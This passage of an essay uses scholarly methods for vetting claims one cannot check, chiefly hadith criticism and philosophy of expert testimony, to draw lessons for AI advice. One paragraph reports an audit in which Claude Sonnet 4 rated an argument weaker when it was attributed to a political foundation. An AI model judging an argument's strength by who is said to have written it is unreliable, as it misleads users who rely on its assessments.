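# How communities judged claims they could not check, and what their methods suggest for AI advice

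## The problem of judging a claim one cannot check

People get most of what they believe about medicine, law, history and distant events from others, and they can check very little of it. Some communities have had to judge such claims systematically. Muslim scholars sorted reports about the Prophet Muhammad, ancient Israelites and later Christians tested prophets, editors reconstructed books whose originals were lost, and judges decide which experts a jury may hear. Anyone who asks an AI system about a matter beyond their competence now faces the same difficulty. Philosophers study it under the heading of testimony, meaning a statement that a source offers for others to believe on its word.

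Suppose a patient has a shadow on a lung scan. One doctor thinks it is an old scar and advises waiting. Another thinks it is an early cancer and wants to operate next week. They cannot both be right, but the patient cannot read a scan and so has no way to make a direct check, which means finding out whether a claim is true by examining the matter itself, without relying on who said it. A biopsy would help, but the patient would still be relying on testimony, this time from the pathologist who examined the tissue.

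The remaining option is vetting, which means deciding how far to rely on a claim by examining its source, the route by which it arrived, its fit with other knowledge, or the method behind it. The patient can ask where each doctor trained, or whether either of them earns more by operating. A hospital could run a stronger check by giving both doctors old scans from patients whose later surgery settled the diagnosis, and counting the mistakes. This is a known-answer test, a trial of a source or a vetting method on cases whose correct answer the tester already knows. It works only if someone has at some point checked those cases directly.

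When one cannot check a claim, who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence, and a listener who ignores them discards information. Vetting the speaker can still look like poor reasoning, because people often say that one should weigh an argument and ignore who makes it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a paper on how AI systems ought to treat sources, accepts that rule where one can inspect the claim directly but rejects it for testimony.

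### Can only a doctor judge a doctor?

Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue of the fourth century BCE (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1927), gives an early and very pessimistic treatment of the patient's problem. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, defines temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates agrees that this knowledge would be a great benefit if anyone had it, because households and cities could give every task to someone who understood it, and people would live without error.

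Then he asks how someone who has this science would tell a real doctor from a pretender. Discussing knowledge in general would not be enough, because medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. The examiner would have to find out whether the doctor's statements about them are true and whether the treatments are right, which nobody can do without knowing medicine. So the examiner would have to be a doctor too, and in general a craftsman can identify only others who practice the same craft.

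The conclusion applies only to a person who has nothing but knowledge about knowledge to rely on. Tsouna (2022) points out in *Plato's Charmides* that Socrates means the ability to tell experts from frauds reliably and expertly. He does not deny that people make rough guesses and sometimes guess well. Tsouna also suspects a joke at Critias' expense, because Critias passes Socrates off as a doctor early in the dialogue and, by this argument, could not have known whether he was lying.

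Aristotle thought the distinction between doctors and non-doctors was too sharp. *Experts in Politics* (Lane 2024), a lecture on the ancient debate, sets out his reply that masters of medicine, ordinary practitioners and people with only a general education in medicine can all judge a doctor. Lane compares them to a gymnastics judge who never performed at the level of the gymnasts. A patient whose sister is a nurse could therefore ask her about a doctor, but Aristotle's reply doesn't help a patient who knows no medicine and has nobody to ask who does.

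John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asks instead whether it is reasonable to rely on an expert whose reasons one cannot see. Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to think that A has investigated the matter properly. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could never understand A's evidence. These reasons are unusual because they concern A's competence, and B's learning that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. B may also rely on C's opinion of A, but someone in the chain must have the evidence. Hardwig concedes that some philosophers would call B's reasons evidence too, and says that his argument depends little on the word.

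Hardwig argues mainly that the alternative is worse, because a person who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and untested beliefs. And if it were always irrational to believe something without having the evidence in hand, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be, which is absurd. Scientists have to rely on others too. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. He observes that many coauthors on such a paper will not know how a given number in it was produced.

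This argument supports a patient who trusts one doctor, but it is much less useful to a patient whose two doctors disagree. Hardwig mentions the second patient in a footnote, calls the practical problem "often excruciating", and says only that the patient should not attempt a diagnosis, even after some reading. When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, a layperson must either suspend belief, which someone who may have lung cancer cannot do for long, or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

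### Five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up the case that Hardwig leaves in the footnote, in which a novice with no usable opinion on the subject faces two experts who contradict each other. Goldman holds that the novice can still have reasons for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other, and he lists five sources of such reasons. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, examines the same list and concludes that it fails novices in the very cases where they don't know whom to trust.

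The patient could listen to the two doctors argue. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the patient may notice that one doctor answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and may take this as a sign of greater expertise. It is also a sign of more practice at arguing. Goldman grants that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy goes further and expects a prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

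The patient could also find out what other doctors think. But agreement among experts is evidence only if they did not all get their opinion from the same source. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, where even a thousand followers agreeing adds nothing to what the guru has already said. Similarly, six doctors who trained under one professor and repeat the professor's view of lung shadows add little to that view. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle about dependent opinions that Goldman uses to support this. A novice rarely knows how the experts reached their view. Levy adds that some dependence is healthy, since scientists have to trust each other's results, and that judging how much is too much takes knowledge of the field.

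Credentials, which Goldman groups with other appraisals of experts by experts, are easy to look up. But the patient must then decide which appraisers to trust, and a degree certifies what someone once learned, which doesn't guarantee that their advice today is sound. *Misplaced trust in expertise*, a paper on how laypeople come to trust the wrong experts, names Luc Montagnier and Robert Malone among the people who promoted false beliefs about vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Montagnier shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 2008, and Malone did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, so checking diplomas would not have screened out either of them.

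Experts' interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. But both experts may have something to gain. The surgeon earns money by operating, and the cautious doctor may work for an insurer that would rather not pay. A bias that runs through a whole profession is worse, because the colleagues the patient consults will share it.

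Goldman puts most hope in track records, which also give him an answer to Plato. Novices can eventually check some statements that only an expert can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and a novice can recognise this without acquiring that knowledge. A novice can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work. Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, novices can extend their trust to the people those experts train and the colleagues they recommend.

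The weakness of relying on track records is that they are seldom available or clear. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. Levy points out that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. He also suspects a selection effect, in which clear track records settle disputes and the disputes that last are those where the record is obscure or contested.

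That last point seems right for long public controversies such as the one over climate change, which Levy mostly has in mind. It applies less to the patient, whose dispute is a week old and who may simply not have asked how often each doctor has been wrong. Levy's broader claim is harder to answer. He thinks novices use Goldman's criteria all the time, but only to extend trust they already have, from a university or a newspaper to the person it endorses. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions can therefore apply the criteria carefully and stay wrong. Goldman could accept much of this. The two disagree about whether a novice can find any initial grounds for judging experts that do not themselves rest on trust. The best candidate is a case where the answer has become known, which known-answer tests are designed to supply.

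### Authenticity and truth

The patient at least knows who is speaking. With an old report or a copied book, even that may be in doubt. A statement is authentic if it really comes from the source to which people ascribe it, whether or not it is true. A general's letter home after a battle might claim four thousand enemy dead. An examiner may establish beyond doubt from the handwriting, paper and ink that the general wrote it, but the general may still have miscounted or boasted. A forger might even have put the correct figure into a fake letter to make it convincing.

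A statement's authenticity supports its truth only if we also assume that the source was in a position to know and was being honest. For a Muslim jurist who accepts the Prophet's authority, proof that the Prophet gave a certain ruling largely settles the law. A historian who does not accept that authority learns only what the Prophet said.

People easily confuse the two questions, and AI models can too. In an exploratory audit that Loi ran, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of a short argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt. It gave the argument 0.65 out of 1 when no author was named, and 0.58 when the same text was attributed to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats. The model's written explanation included doubts about the "authenticity or representativeness" of the stance. It is reasonable to wonder whether the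 foundation would have written the argument, but the answer does not change how strong the argument is. The model rated the versions one after another in a single conversation, so the order may explain some of the drop.

### Four practices

Levy would stop coaching individuals and instead build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did for buyers who no longer knew the sellers personally. Communities had tried this long before. Each of the four below began with a narrower question than whether a claim was true, one it thought it had a better chance of answering.

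Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad, who died in 632, said or did. Jurists drew law and ritual from them, so a false report could change how people prayed, married or inherited. Specialists tried to determine whether he had said or done what a report claimed, and paid close attention to the isnad, the list of people who had supposedly passed it along. Hadith criticism took shape among Muslim scholars in the eighth century and matured in the ninth, when al-Bukhari (died 870) compiled the most respected Sunni collection.

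Communities had to judge whether a prophet spoke for God. The rules in Deuteronomy, much of which scholars commonly date to around the seventh century BCE, address the whole community and prescribe death for a prophet who speaks falsely in God's name. Listeners also had a lot to lose, since kings consulted prophets before going to war. In the Christian churches, the task of judging such claims passed largely to clergy and theologians, who were still examining visionaries at the end of the Middle Ages.

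Textual critics try to establish what an author wrote, usually without the original manuscript and from copies that disagree. Scholars at Alexandria were comparing copies of Homer in the third century BCE, and editors in nineteenth-century Germany turned such comparison into a formal method. The wording of scripture and of most ancient literature depends on textual critics' work. Land and political power sometimes depended on it too, when the document was a charter.

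Jurors hear experts on matters they cannot check, and someone may lose their freedom because of the verdict. American judges therefore screen experts beforehand, deciding whether their methods are fit to present in court. The leading rule for this screening came from Frye v. United States (1923) until the Supreme Court replaced it with the Daubert standard in 1993. A judge who lets an expert testify is not telling the jury to believe the expert, and Goldman distinguishes these two decisions.

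Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Within seconds it gives a fluent answer with reasons, which the user cannot check, just as the patient could not read the scan. Levy remarks that anyone can see when ChatGPT has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a wrong answer in good prose looks just like a right one. The user still has to decide whether to take the medicines together, regardless of whether the answer counts as testimony.

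## Chains of named transmitters in hadith criticism

A hadith critic working around 850 wanted to know what the Prophet Muhammad had said or done more than two centuries earlier. No witnesses were still alive, so the critic could only examine the people who claimed to have passed on their reports. One hadith, for example, says that the Prophet entered Mecca at its conquest wearing a mail helmet. The scholar Malik (died 796) learned this from his teacher al-Zuhri (died 742), who learned it from Anas, who had known the Prophet. This list of names is called the isnad, and the content of the report, here the statement about the helmet, is called the matn.

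The historian Jonathan Brown, in an account for the Yaqeen Institute, describes how Sunni scholars vetted hadiths in three steps. They demanded an isnad (the chain of named transmitters), then checked the people in it, then looked for corroboration from another source that gave the same report or content. Each later step dealt with a kind of cheating that the one before it could not stop. The steps became a formal method around the middle of the eighth century, with Malik in Medina and Shu'ba ibn al-Hajjaj (died 776) in Basra.

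### Why people began to ask for names

False reports about the Prophet multiplied in the late seventh century, when Muslims were fighting each other over who should rule and what to believe. The best-known account of how people responded comes from Muhammad ibn Sirin, a scholar of Basra who died in 728. He reportedly said that nobody used to ask about isnads (chains of transmitters), but that when civil war broke out, people began to demand the names of sources. They accepted hadith from those who kept to the Prophet's practice and ignored those from heretics.

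Pavlovitch (2018), in *The Origin of the Isnād and al-Mukhtār b. Abī 'Ubayd's Revolt*, doubts that Ibn Sirin said this. Nearly every isnad for the saying runs through one man, Isma'il ibn Zakariyya, who worked in Baghdad and died in 789. The saying also divides Muslims into followers of the Prophet's practice and heretics, in terms that became common only about a century after Ibn Sirin. But Pavlovitch still thinks the saying is roughly right about when people began asking about isnads. He points to a neglected report from Ibrahim al-Nakha'i, a scholar of Kufa who died around 715, that people first asked about them in the days of al-Mukhtar. Al-Mukhtar led a messianic revolt in Kufa from 685 to 687. A hostile ninth-century writer claims that al-Mukhtar paid a thousand dinars to anyone who would spread traditions that helped his cause.

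Later Muslim experts generally held that the scrutiny of transmitters began right after the Prophet's death, but a report from al-Nakha'i puts the start decades later. Pavlovitch argues that the report is probably a genuine memory, because nobody had an obvious reason to invent a later date. I would put less weight on this argument than Pavlovitch does.

Pavlovitch also shows that ninth-century Sunnis saw al-Mukhtar as a model heretic, which would have given them a reason to blame him. A date near the 680s is still plausible, because by then many people who had known the Prophet were dead and rival parties wanted to claim the Prophet's support.

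### Step one: asking for an isnad

The scholar Ibn al-Mubarak (died 797) said that without the isnad anyone could say whatever they wanted. The jurist al-Shafi'i (died 820) compared a person who collects knowledge without isnads to someone gathering firewood in the dark, who may pick up a viper with the sticks.

Requiring an isnad, a chain of named transmitters, kept sayings out of the scholars' collections when the people repeating them had no source to name. Brown imagines recent converts in Kufa crediting the Prophet with bits of Christian or Zoroastrian lore. But a forger could invent an isnad, and an honest person could name a source who was a fool, so critics had to investigate the people named.

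### Step two: grading the transmitters

Critics wanted transmitters to be upright and accurate. Upright transmitters were honest, held correct beliefs and behaved decently. Accurate ones passed reports on as they had heard them. Later theorists usually put uprightness first, but the Yemeni scholar al-San'ani (died 1768) pointed out that the early critics had cared much more about accuracy.

Critics kept accepting hadith from Isma'il ibn Ulayya, who died in 809, because he transmitted reliably, even though he once got so drunk that he needed a donkey to get home. They also accepted hadith from transmitters they considered heretical, although Ibn Sirin's saying describes people asking for names in order to exclude heretics. Al-Bukhari, the most revered of the Sunni critics, included two hadith from an extreme Kharijite, a member of a sect that Sunnis considered heretical. The critic Ibn Ma'in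 said of one Shi'ite transmitter that he would sooner fall from the sky than misrepresent half a word. Critics also had little choice, because few hadith would have survived without such people, as Brown notes.

Critics treated lying about hadith differently. Sulayman al-Shadhakuni (died 848 or 849) had the best memory for hadith of his time, but critics excluded him because he was known to alter them to suit the occasion. He once impressed a gathering by announcing that he knew a hadith from Rayy that Abu Zur'a, a leading critic from that city, did not. People concluded that he had made it up on the spot. A transmitter's good memory does not protect against lying and may even help a liar, because someone who knows thousands of real hadith also knows what a convincing fake should look like.

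#### How critics measured accuracy

Goldman's novice can check an astronomer's prediction by waiting for the eclipse. Hadith critics could not ask the Prophet whether a report was accurate, but they could compare a transmitter's reports with those of other students of the same teacher.

If a man reports fifty hadith from a teacher and the teacher's other students report forty-eight of them too, he probably listened carefully. If they recognise only five, he is careless or dishonest. A critic would repeat the comparison for each of the man's teachers, relying on a good memory and on collections that scholars had arranged by transmitter. Al-Shafi'i used the results to defend reports that came from only one person. If other students confirm what a man reports from three of his teachers, a critic has some reason to believe what he alone reports from a fourth.

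This comparison shows whether a student repeats the teacher faithfully, but not whether the teacher was right. To check that, the critic must compare the teacher's reports with those of the teacher's own fellow students, and so on back along the isnad.

Christopher Melchert gives an example of the method in a chapter of *Islam at 250* (Sijpesteijn and Adang, 2020). Al-Bukhari distrusted Ata al-Khurasani, who transmitted from Sa'id ibn al-Musayyab, a famous jurist of Medina. When one of Sa'id's students asked him about a hadith that Ata reported from him, Sa'id replied that Ata had attributed a lie to him. A different student of Sa'id contradicted Ata on another point. Al-Bukhari's pupil al-Tirmidhi objected that a third man, Qatada, agreed with Ata on that point, but al-Bukhari answered that Qatada had probably got it from Ata. Al-Tirmidhi still called Ata trustworthy, because Malik and other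 respected scholars had transmitted from him.

Character was also harder to investigate than accuracy. A critic could still compare the reports of someone who had been dead for a century, but by then nobody remembered how that person had behaved. Al-Bukhari compiled a huge biographical dictionary of transmitters, but in a sample of 200 entries only 6% contained any judgement of the person's trustworthiness. Melchert concludes that the dictionary's main purpose was to identify the people named in isnads.

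#### Grades and unknown people

Critics could not grade a transmitter they could not identify, and an isnad might name only "someone", "Ahmad", or a group of people in Medina. By the middle of the ninth century, critics had agreed to grade a person only if two well-known transmitters had narrated from them. Otherwise they classed the person as unknown and treated the report as unreliable. This rule must have led them to reject some true reports from obscure people, but it also made witnesses harder to invent.

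Early critics each used their own terms for grading transmitters. By the early tenth century, critics had settled on conventional terms, and Ibn Abi Hatim al-Razi (died 938) listed them and stated how reports from transmitters of each grade could be used.

| Grade | What scholars could do with the transmitter's hadith |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Use them as proof in law without hesitation |
| Sincere | Record them, and use them as proof if corroborated |
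| Venerable | Use them as corroboration, depending on their strength |
| Righteous | Use them as corroboration, depending on their strength |
| Lenient on hadith | Use them as corroboration |
| Not strong | Still use them as corroboration |
| Weak | Use them as corroboration, but never on their own |
| Liar, abandoned | Nothing |

Only the bottom grade excluded a transmitter completely. Most of the other grades described people whose word was not enough by itself but could still support someone else's. Ibn Mahdi, a critic in Basra who died in 814, defended keeping transmitters who made mistakes but whose hadith were mostly sound. He said that if critics abandoned them, everybody's hadith would disappear.

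### Did each transmitter hear it from the next?

An isnad of reliable people is still worth little if two neighbouring transmitters never spoke. Someone else must have carried the report between them, and that person could have been anyone. Critics therefore required a contiguous isnad, in which each transmitter had received the report directly from the one before.

Hadith critics paid close attention to wording. "He narrated to me", "he reported to us" and "I heard from him" all meant direct transmission, unless the speaker was a known liar. "According to" left open whether the transmission was direct. Al-Awza'i, a Syrian jurist, once gave a student a book of his hadith, and the student asked whether he could say "he narrated to me". Al-Awza'i told him to say that only of hadith he had heard al-Awza'i narrate. For the rest, the student should say "al-Awza'i said" or "according to al-Awza'i".

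Critics disagreed about when to take "according to" as a sign of direct transmission. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj (died 875), whose collection ranks beside al-Bukhari's, did so if the two people lived at the same time and had probably met. Some later scholars wanted proof that the two had met at least once.

Handbooks often say that critics compared dates of birth and death to see whether two transmitters could have met. Melchert thinks that critics seldom did so in the ninth century. Among 717 comments in a collection by al-Tirmidhi, Melchert noticed only one in which al-Bukhari rejected a hadith because of a birth date. Alqama had supposedly heard the hadith from his father, but al-Bukhari said that Alqama was born six months after his father died. This case is doubtful, because al-Bukhari's own dictionary says that Alqama did hear from his father and that it was Alqama's brother who was born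 after their father's death. Scholars also worked out many dates from isnads, so those dates could not serve as an independent check on the isnads.

#### Concealed intermediaries

A transmitter could leave someone out of the chain without lying outright, a practice critics called tadlis. The transmitter used vague wording, such as "so-and-so said", to suggest having heard the report directly from that person when it had come through someone else.

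Tadlis was often harmless. A student might leave a lecture to relieve himself, get the hadith he had missed from a classmate, and later cite only the teacher. Others used tadlis to hide a source whom critics would have rejected. In one story, al-A'mash, a leading transmitter in Kufa, got a man to tell him a hadith that the man had received through Hisham and Sa'id from Mujahid. Al-A'mash then passed it on as if he had heard it directly from Mujahid, omitting the man, Hisham and Sa'id from the isnad.

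Shu'ba was the only transmitter with a reputation for never omitting people from his chains, so critics could not reject everyone who did. Instead, they questioned transmitters to find out whom each one tended to omit. Sufyan ibn Uyayna left out only reliable people, so critics trusted him even when his wording left unclear whether he had heard a report directly. Ibn Ishaq, the author of a famous biography of the Prophet, often left out weak transmitters, so critics trusted him only when he said he had heard a report directly.

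A similar problem arose when someone quoted the Prophet without having met him and named nobody in between. Critics almost always considered such reports unreliable, but they investigated some of the people who made them. Ibn Sirin thought his contemporary al-Hasan al-Basri accepted hadith from anyone, and therefore considered his incomplete reports useless. The later critic Yahya al-Qattan said he had studied all of al-Hasan's incomplete reports and found versions with full isnads for all but two.

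### Step three: looking for corroboration

A forger could still attach the isnad of respected people to a new saying. Researching those people would not expose this, because they really were reliable and really had met. Critics therefore looked for corroboration of the hadith itself, and they distinguished two kinds. A second student reporting the same thing from the same teacher supported that particular line of transmission. A report of the same or a similar saying from a second Companion, one of the Muslims who had seen the Prophet, supported the idea that the Prophet had said something of the kind.

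Ibn Hibban, a critic who died in 965, explains the search with an example. Hammad ibn Salama reports something from Ayyub, who had it from Ibn Sirin, who had it from the Companion Abu Hurayra, who had it from the Prophet. None of Ayyub's other students report it. Ibn Hibban tells the critic to find out whether Hammad ever reported it before suspecting him. If Hammad's students in general report it from him, then he did. If only one of them does, the mistake may be that student's.

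If Hammad did say it, the critic next asks whether any reliable person other than Ayyub reports it from Ibn Sirin. If not, the critic looks for someone other than Ibn Sirin who reports it from Abu Hurayra, and then for someone other than Abu Hurayra who reports it from the Prophet. Success at any of these levels gives the report some basis, although it doesn't confirm that Ayyub taught it. If all three searches fail, and the report also contradicts what the three people in the isnad are known to have transmitted, Ibn Hibban declares it a forgery and its lone narrator the forger.

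The last step goes too far, because Hammad might have misremembered, or attached the wrong isnad to a saying he had heard elsewhere, and the result would look the same. The earlier steps are more careful because they separate who introduced a report from whether it has any basis. They also show that critics worked backward in time, though a modern reader tends to think that an isnad starts with the Prophet. For the critic, as Brown explains, it started with the person who had just told him the hadith, and it reached further back only as he verified each link.

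Critics did not expect corroboration for everything, because someone who had studied with a teacher for ten years would know hadith that six-month students had missed. When someone asked the critic Abu Hatim al-Razi to fault the Egyptian scholar Layth's secretary for reporting things from Layth that nobody else knew, Abu Hatim replied sarcastically that the secretary had lived and travelled with Layth. The hadith about the helmet also had no corroboration. Critics accepted it because Malik and al-Zuhri knew so many hadith, and others confirmed so many of them, that they were the most likely to know a rare one.

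Critics did not give lesser transmitters such credit. Another hadith says that teaching one's child good manners is better than giving a bushel to charity. Its message is hard to object to, but critics rejected it because it had only one isnad, and two of the people in it were not consistently reliable.

### The conditions of a sound hadith

Ibn al-Salah, who lectured on hadith in Damascus in the 1230s, gave the definition of a sound (sahih) hadith from which later scholars started. The reference site islam.wiki sets out its five conditions:

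1. The isnad is continuous.
2. Every transmitter is upright.
3. Every transmitter is accurate.
4. The report does not contradict stronger reports.
5. It has no hidden defect.

A hadith has a hidden defect when it looks fine at first but contains a flaw. A specialist might discover that two transmitters lived at the same time but could not have passed this report between them. According to *Lesson 11- Continuation of the conditions of Sahih* (2023), a lesson on Ibn al-Salah's text, the first condition for a sahih hadith requires proof that each transmitter heard the report from the one above. This is stricter than Muslim's rule for reports transmitted with the phrase "according to". The hadith scholar Akram Nadwi, in *The True Meaning of Ṣaḥīḥ*, adds that the isnad must be free of tadlis. He also says that experts have used the word sahih in several senses, all of which concern authenticity,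 that is, whether a report reliably goes back to its source.

Ibn al-Salah wrote almost four centuries after al-Bukhari, and the early critics did not work through a checklist. One disputed hadith says that the yield goes with the guaranty. It applies when someone buys a slave, puts him to work, finds a fault and returns him. The buyer keeps what the slave earned, because the buyer would have borne the loss if the slave had died.

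Al-Tirmidhi asked al-Bukhari about a hadith. One isnad (chain of transmitters) ran through a man from whom al-Bukhari knew no other hadith, so there was no record to test. Another ran through a man he considered worthless as a transmitter. Al-Tirmidhi suggested a third source, but al-Bukhari did not recognise the report as that man's. A fourth man had reportedly cited it during a debate, but nobody knew whether he had heard it from his supposed teacher. Al-Bukhari judged the hadith weak.

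Al-Tirmidhi nevertheless put it in his collection, called it good and sound, and added that scholars followed it in practice. Melchert counts more than a dozen other hadith that al-Tirmidhi says all scholars follow, though he admits they are uncorroborated or unsound. Agreement with established practice is some evidence for a hadith, since a community may remember a rule better than it remembers who first reported it. But the argument can become circular, because people also cited hadith to justify those practices.

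### When critics disagreed

Critics often graded the same transmitter very differently. Malik and Ibn Hanbal considered Ibn Ishaq highly unreliable, partly because he accepted reports from questionable narrators and from Christians and Jews. Shu'ba thought him impeccable. Sometimes the disagreement was only apparent, because a critic might rate a man highly for his reports from one teacher and poorly for those from another. Critics also changed their minds, as al-Bukhari did when he lowered one transmitter from "good" to "weak".

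Later scholars usually let criticism outweigh approval if the critic gave a reason. This makes sense because someone who approves of a transmitter may not have noticed the fault. But these scholars did not accept enemies as fair judges of each other. Malik and Ibn Ishaq had a well-documented feud, so Malik's opinion of Ibn Ishaq counted for less.

They also adjusted for the direction of a critic's known bias. Al-Juzajani hated Shi'ism. When he dismissed someone as a Shi'ite heretic, later scholars assumed that he was exaggerating, but when he approved of someone, they could be sure that the person had no Shi'ite leanings. Praise from Ibn Ma'in carried great weight because he was so harsh. The patient with the lung shadow could likewise find advice to wait more convincing from a surgeon who earns money by operating.

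Another critic, Ibn Adi (died about 975), often avoided the question of whom to trust by going back to the reports. He would overturn an earlier critic's disapproval of a transmitter by remarking that he had found nothing uncorroborated among the transmitter's hadith. Others who knew enough hadith could repeat his comparison. Comparing reports also helped critics work across sectarian lines. Sunnis gave great weight to the judgements of Ibn Uqda (died 944), a fervent Shi'ite.

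### Where grading stopped

Critics did not grade the Companions. By about 900, Sunnis held that every Companion was upright. The accepted definition of a Companion included anyone who had seen the Prophet while a believer, even for a moment, and died a Muslim. Estimates of their number ranged from sixty thousand to more than a hundred thousand, although only 962 appear as transmitters in the six main Sunni collections.

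Sunnis justified their trust in the Companions on religious grounds, including a verse of the Qur'an that calls the believers the best community. Abu Zur'a declared that anyone who criticised a Companion was a heretic. Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) later defended the narrower claim that no Companion had ever lied about the Prophet, though he conceded that one had lied about other matters and that another was a known drunkard.

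The critics also had a practical reason to trust the Companions. Al-Zuhri, the earliest critic, had met only the youngest Companions, and the critics after him knew only the next generation. As Brown points out, they had no real way to test whether the Companions were upright or accurate. The Companions were the one link in every isnad that the critics could not examine, so the critics had to rely on the belief that the Companions had passed on the Prophet's teaching faithfully.

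The Moroccan sociologist Fatima Mernissi challenged this exemption for Companions over a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, reported by the Companion Abu Bakra, which says that people who entrust their affairs to a woman will never prosper. Mernissi noted that the caliph Umar had once had Abu Bakra flogged for false testimony, after he and three others accused someone of adultery and one of them withdrew. She argued that critics should have rejected him immediately, because Malik had required transmitters to be truthful outside hadith too. Melchert observes that her argument is closer to that of early Muslim rationalists, who judged transmitters like witnesses in court, than to al-Bukhari's. Critics who accepted the exemption did not count Abu Bakra's conviction against the hadith.

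## Independent witnesses and the arithmetic of agreement

The law of Moses required at least two witnesses before a court could put anyone to death. In the story of Susanna, part of the Greek versions of the Book of Daniel, two elders try to force Susanna to sleep with them. When she refuses, they testify that they caught her in her garden with a young man. Their testimony meets the two-witness requirement, and the assembly condemns her to death. Then Daniel separates the elders and asks each under which tree he saw the couple. One says a mastic and the other an oak, and the assembly executes the elders instead.

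The elders had agreed on the accusation but not on which tree to name. The second man's testimony had added nothing to the first's, because both were repeating a story they had made up together. Daniel's test could still have failed, because the elders would have passed if they had agreed on a tree beforehand, and two honest men might disagree about a tree they had hardly looked at.

Assyrian kings had a similar worry about the diviners who read the will of the gods in the entrails of sheep. Sargon II died in battle in 705 BCE, and his army never recovered the body. *The Sin of Sargon and Sennacherib's Last Will* (Tadmor, Parpola and Landsberger, 1989) is an edition of a damaged text in which his son Sennacherib asks which sin had brought this on. The history blog Benchgrass (2018) reproduces a translation. Sennacherib divides the diviners into three or four groups that cannot approach or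 speak to one another (the editors restored part of this clause). He asks whether Sargon had placed the gods of Assyria above those of Babylonia, and the groups all say yes. He advises his successor to divide the diviners too.

Sennacherib is an odd person to plead for Babylonia's gods, since he razed Babylon in 689 BCE, according to the inscriptions cited in *The “Sin of Sargon” and Esarhaddon's Reconception of Sennacherib* (2014). Benchgrass presumes the text came from the court of his son Esarhaddon, who rebuilt the city. The separated groups of diviners may therefore be fiction, but the writer evidently expected readers to trust diviners more if they could not confer. Esarhaddon's own inscriptions also publicize agreement. One, in a translation on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, reports unanimous omens about which city's workshop should restore the statues of the gods. It mentions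 separate lists of craftsmen but does not say that the king separated the diviners.

Unanimity among Sennacherib's groups would have been weak evidence anyway. Three groups guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question will all say yes one time in eight, and these groups could tell which answer the king had in mind. They had also learned from the same manuals. Wilhelmi explains in *Materiality and Reality of the Communication of Divine Will* (2015) that diviners got their answer by adding up the favourable and unfavourable signs on the liver. Two groups applying the same rules to the same liver should agree, whatever Sargon had done. Wilhelmi also finds that kings often gave several scholars the same task as a check. The scholars frequently disagreed, but she thinks some may have compared their reports before sending them, to avoid a reprimand.

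### What independence means

Two sources are independent if an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other. In symbols, P(A errs | B errs) = P(A errs), where the bar means "given that". The definition is about errors because accurate witnesses who saw the same thing will agree anyway. Keeping witnesses apart stops them from copying each other's errors, but it does not correct false beliefs they already share, such as the belief that sheep's livers can reveal the future.

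Independence also differs from number. Goldman's guru with a thousand slavish followers supplies a thousand voices and one opinion.

### How many are enough?

Muslim scholars called a report mutawatir if so many people passed it on, at every stage from the first witnesses onward, that they could not plausibly have agreed on a lie. Most theorists held that such a report gives certainty, whereas a hadith with one or a few isnads (chains of named transmitters) gives only probability. They also did not examine the character of a mutawatir report's transmitters, just as people who have never been to Mecca know that it exists without checking whether each traveller who mentioned it was honest.

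The scholars disagreed on how many people this took, proposing four, five, seven, ten, twelve, twenty, forty, seventy or 313, often because the number appears in the Qur'an or in early Muslim history. The Prophet supposedly had forty followers at one early point and 313 fighters beside him at Badr. The theologian al-Baqillani (died 1013) was unsure about five but had a more relevant reason for ruling out four. A judge who hears four witnesses to adultery still has to investigate their character, so four people cannot give certainty by their number alone.

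Al-Ghazali (died 1111) and many later scholars refused to say how many transmitters were enough. They held that there were enough when their reports made the listener certain. Defenders compared this to knowing that bread fills you without knowing how few mouthfuls it takes. This avoids an arbitrary number, but a listener who is certain for bad reasons will conclude that there were enough witnesses. A fixed number would be no better, because forty members of one faction can agree on a lie more easily than five strangers can.

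Al-Ghazali added that the first witnesses must have perceived the thing with their senses. He believed that the world had a beginning in time, but he would not have gained knowledge of it from everyone in Baghdad telling him so. Thousands of people can separately reason their way to the same mistake. Few hadith met the whole standard. Ibn al-Salah thought examples very hard to find, and offered as one the Prophet's warning that anyone who deliberately lies about him will go to hell, which more than sixty Companions reportedly transmitted.

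### Hooper's two formulas

In 1699 the Royal Society's journal printed an anonymous attempt to quantify the credibility of testimony. Historians attribute it to George Hooper, a bishop. The clergyman Edmund Gibson had submitted it for a friend. Sloane Letters' *Letter 0601* summarises his covering note, in which he complained that a recent article in the journal gave an advantage to "Deists and Atheists".

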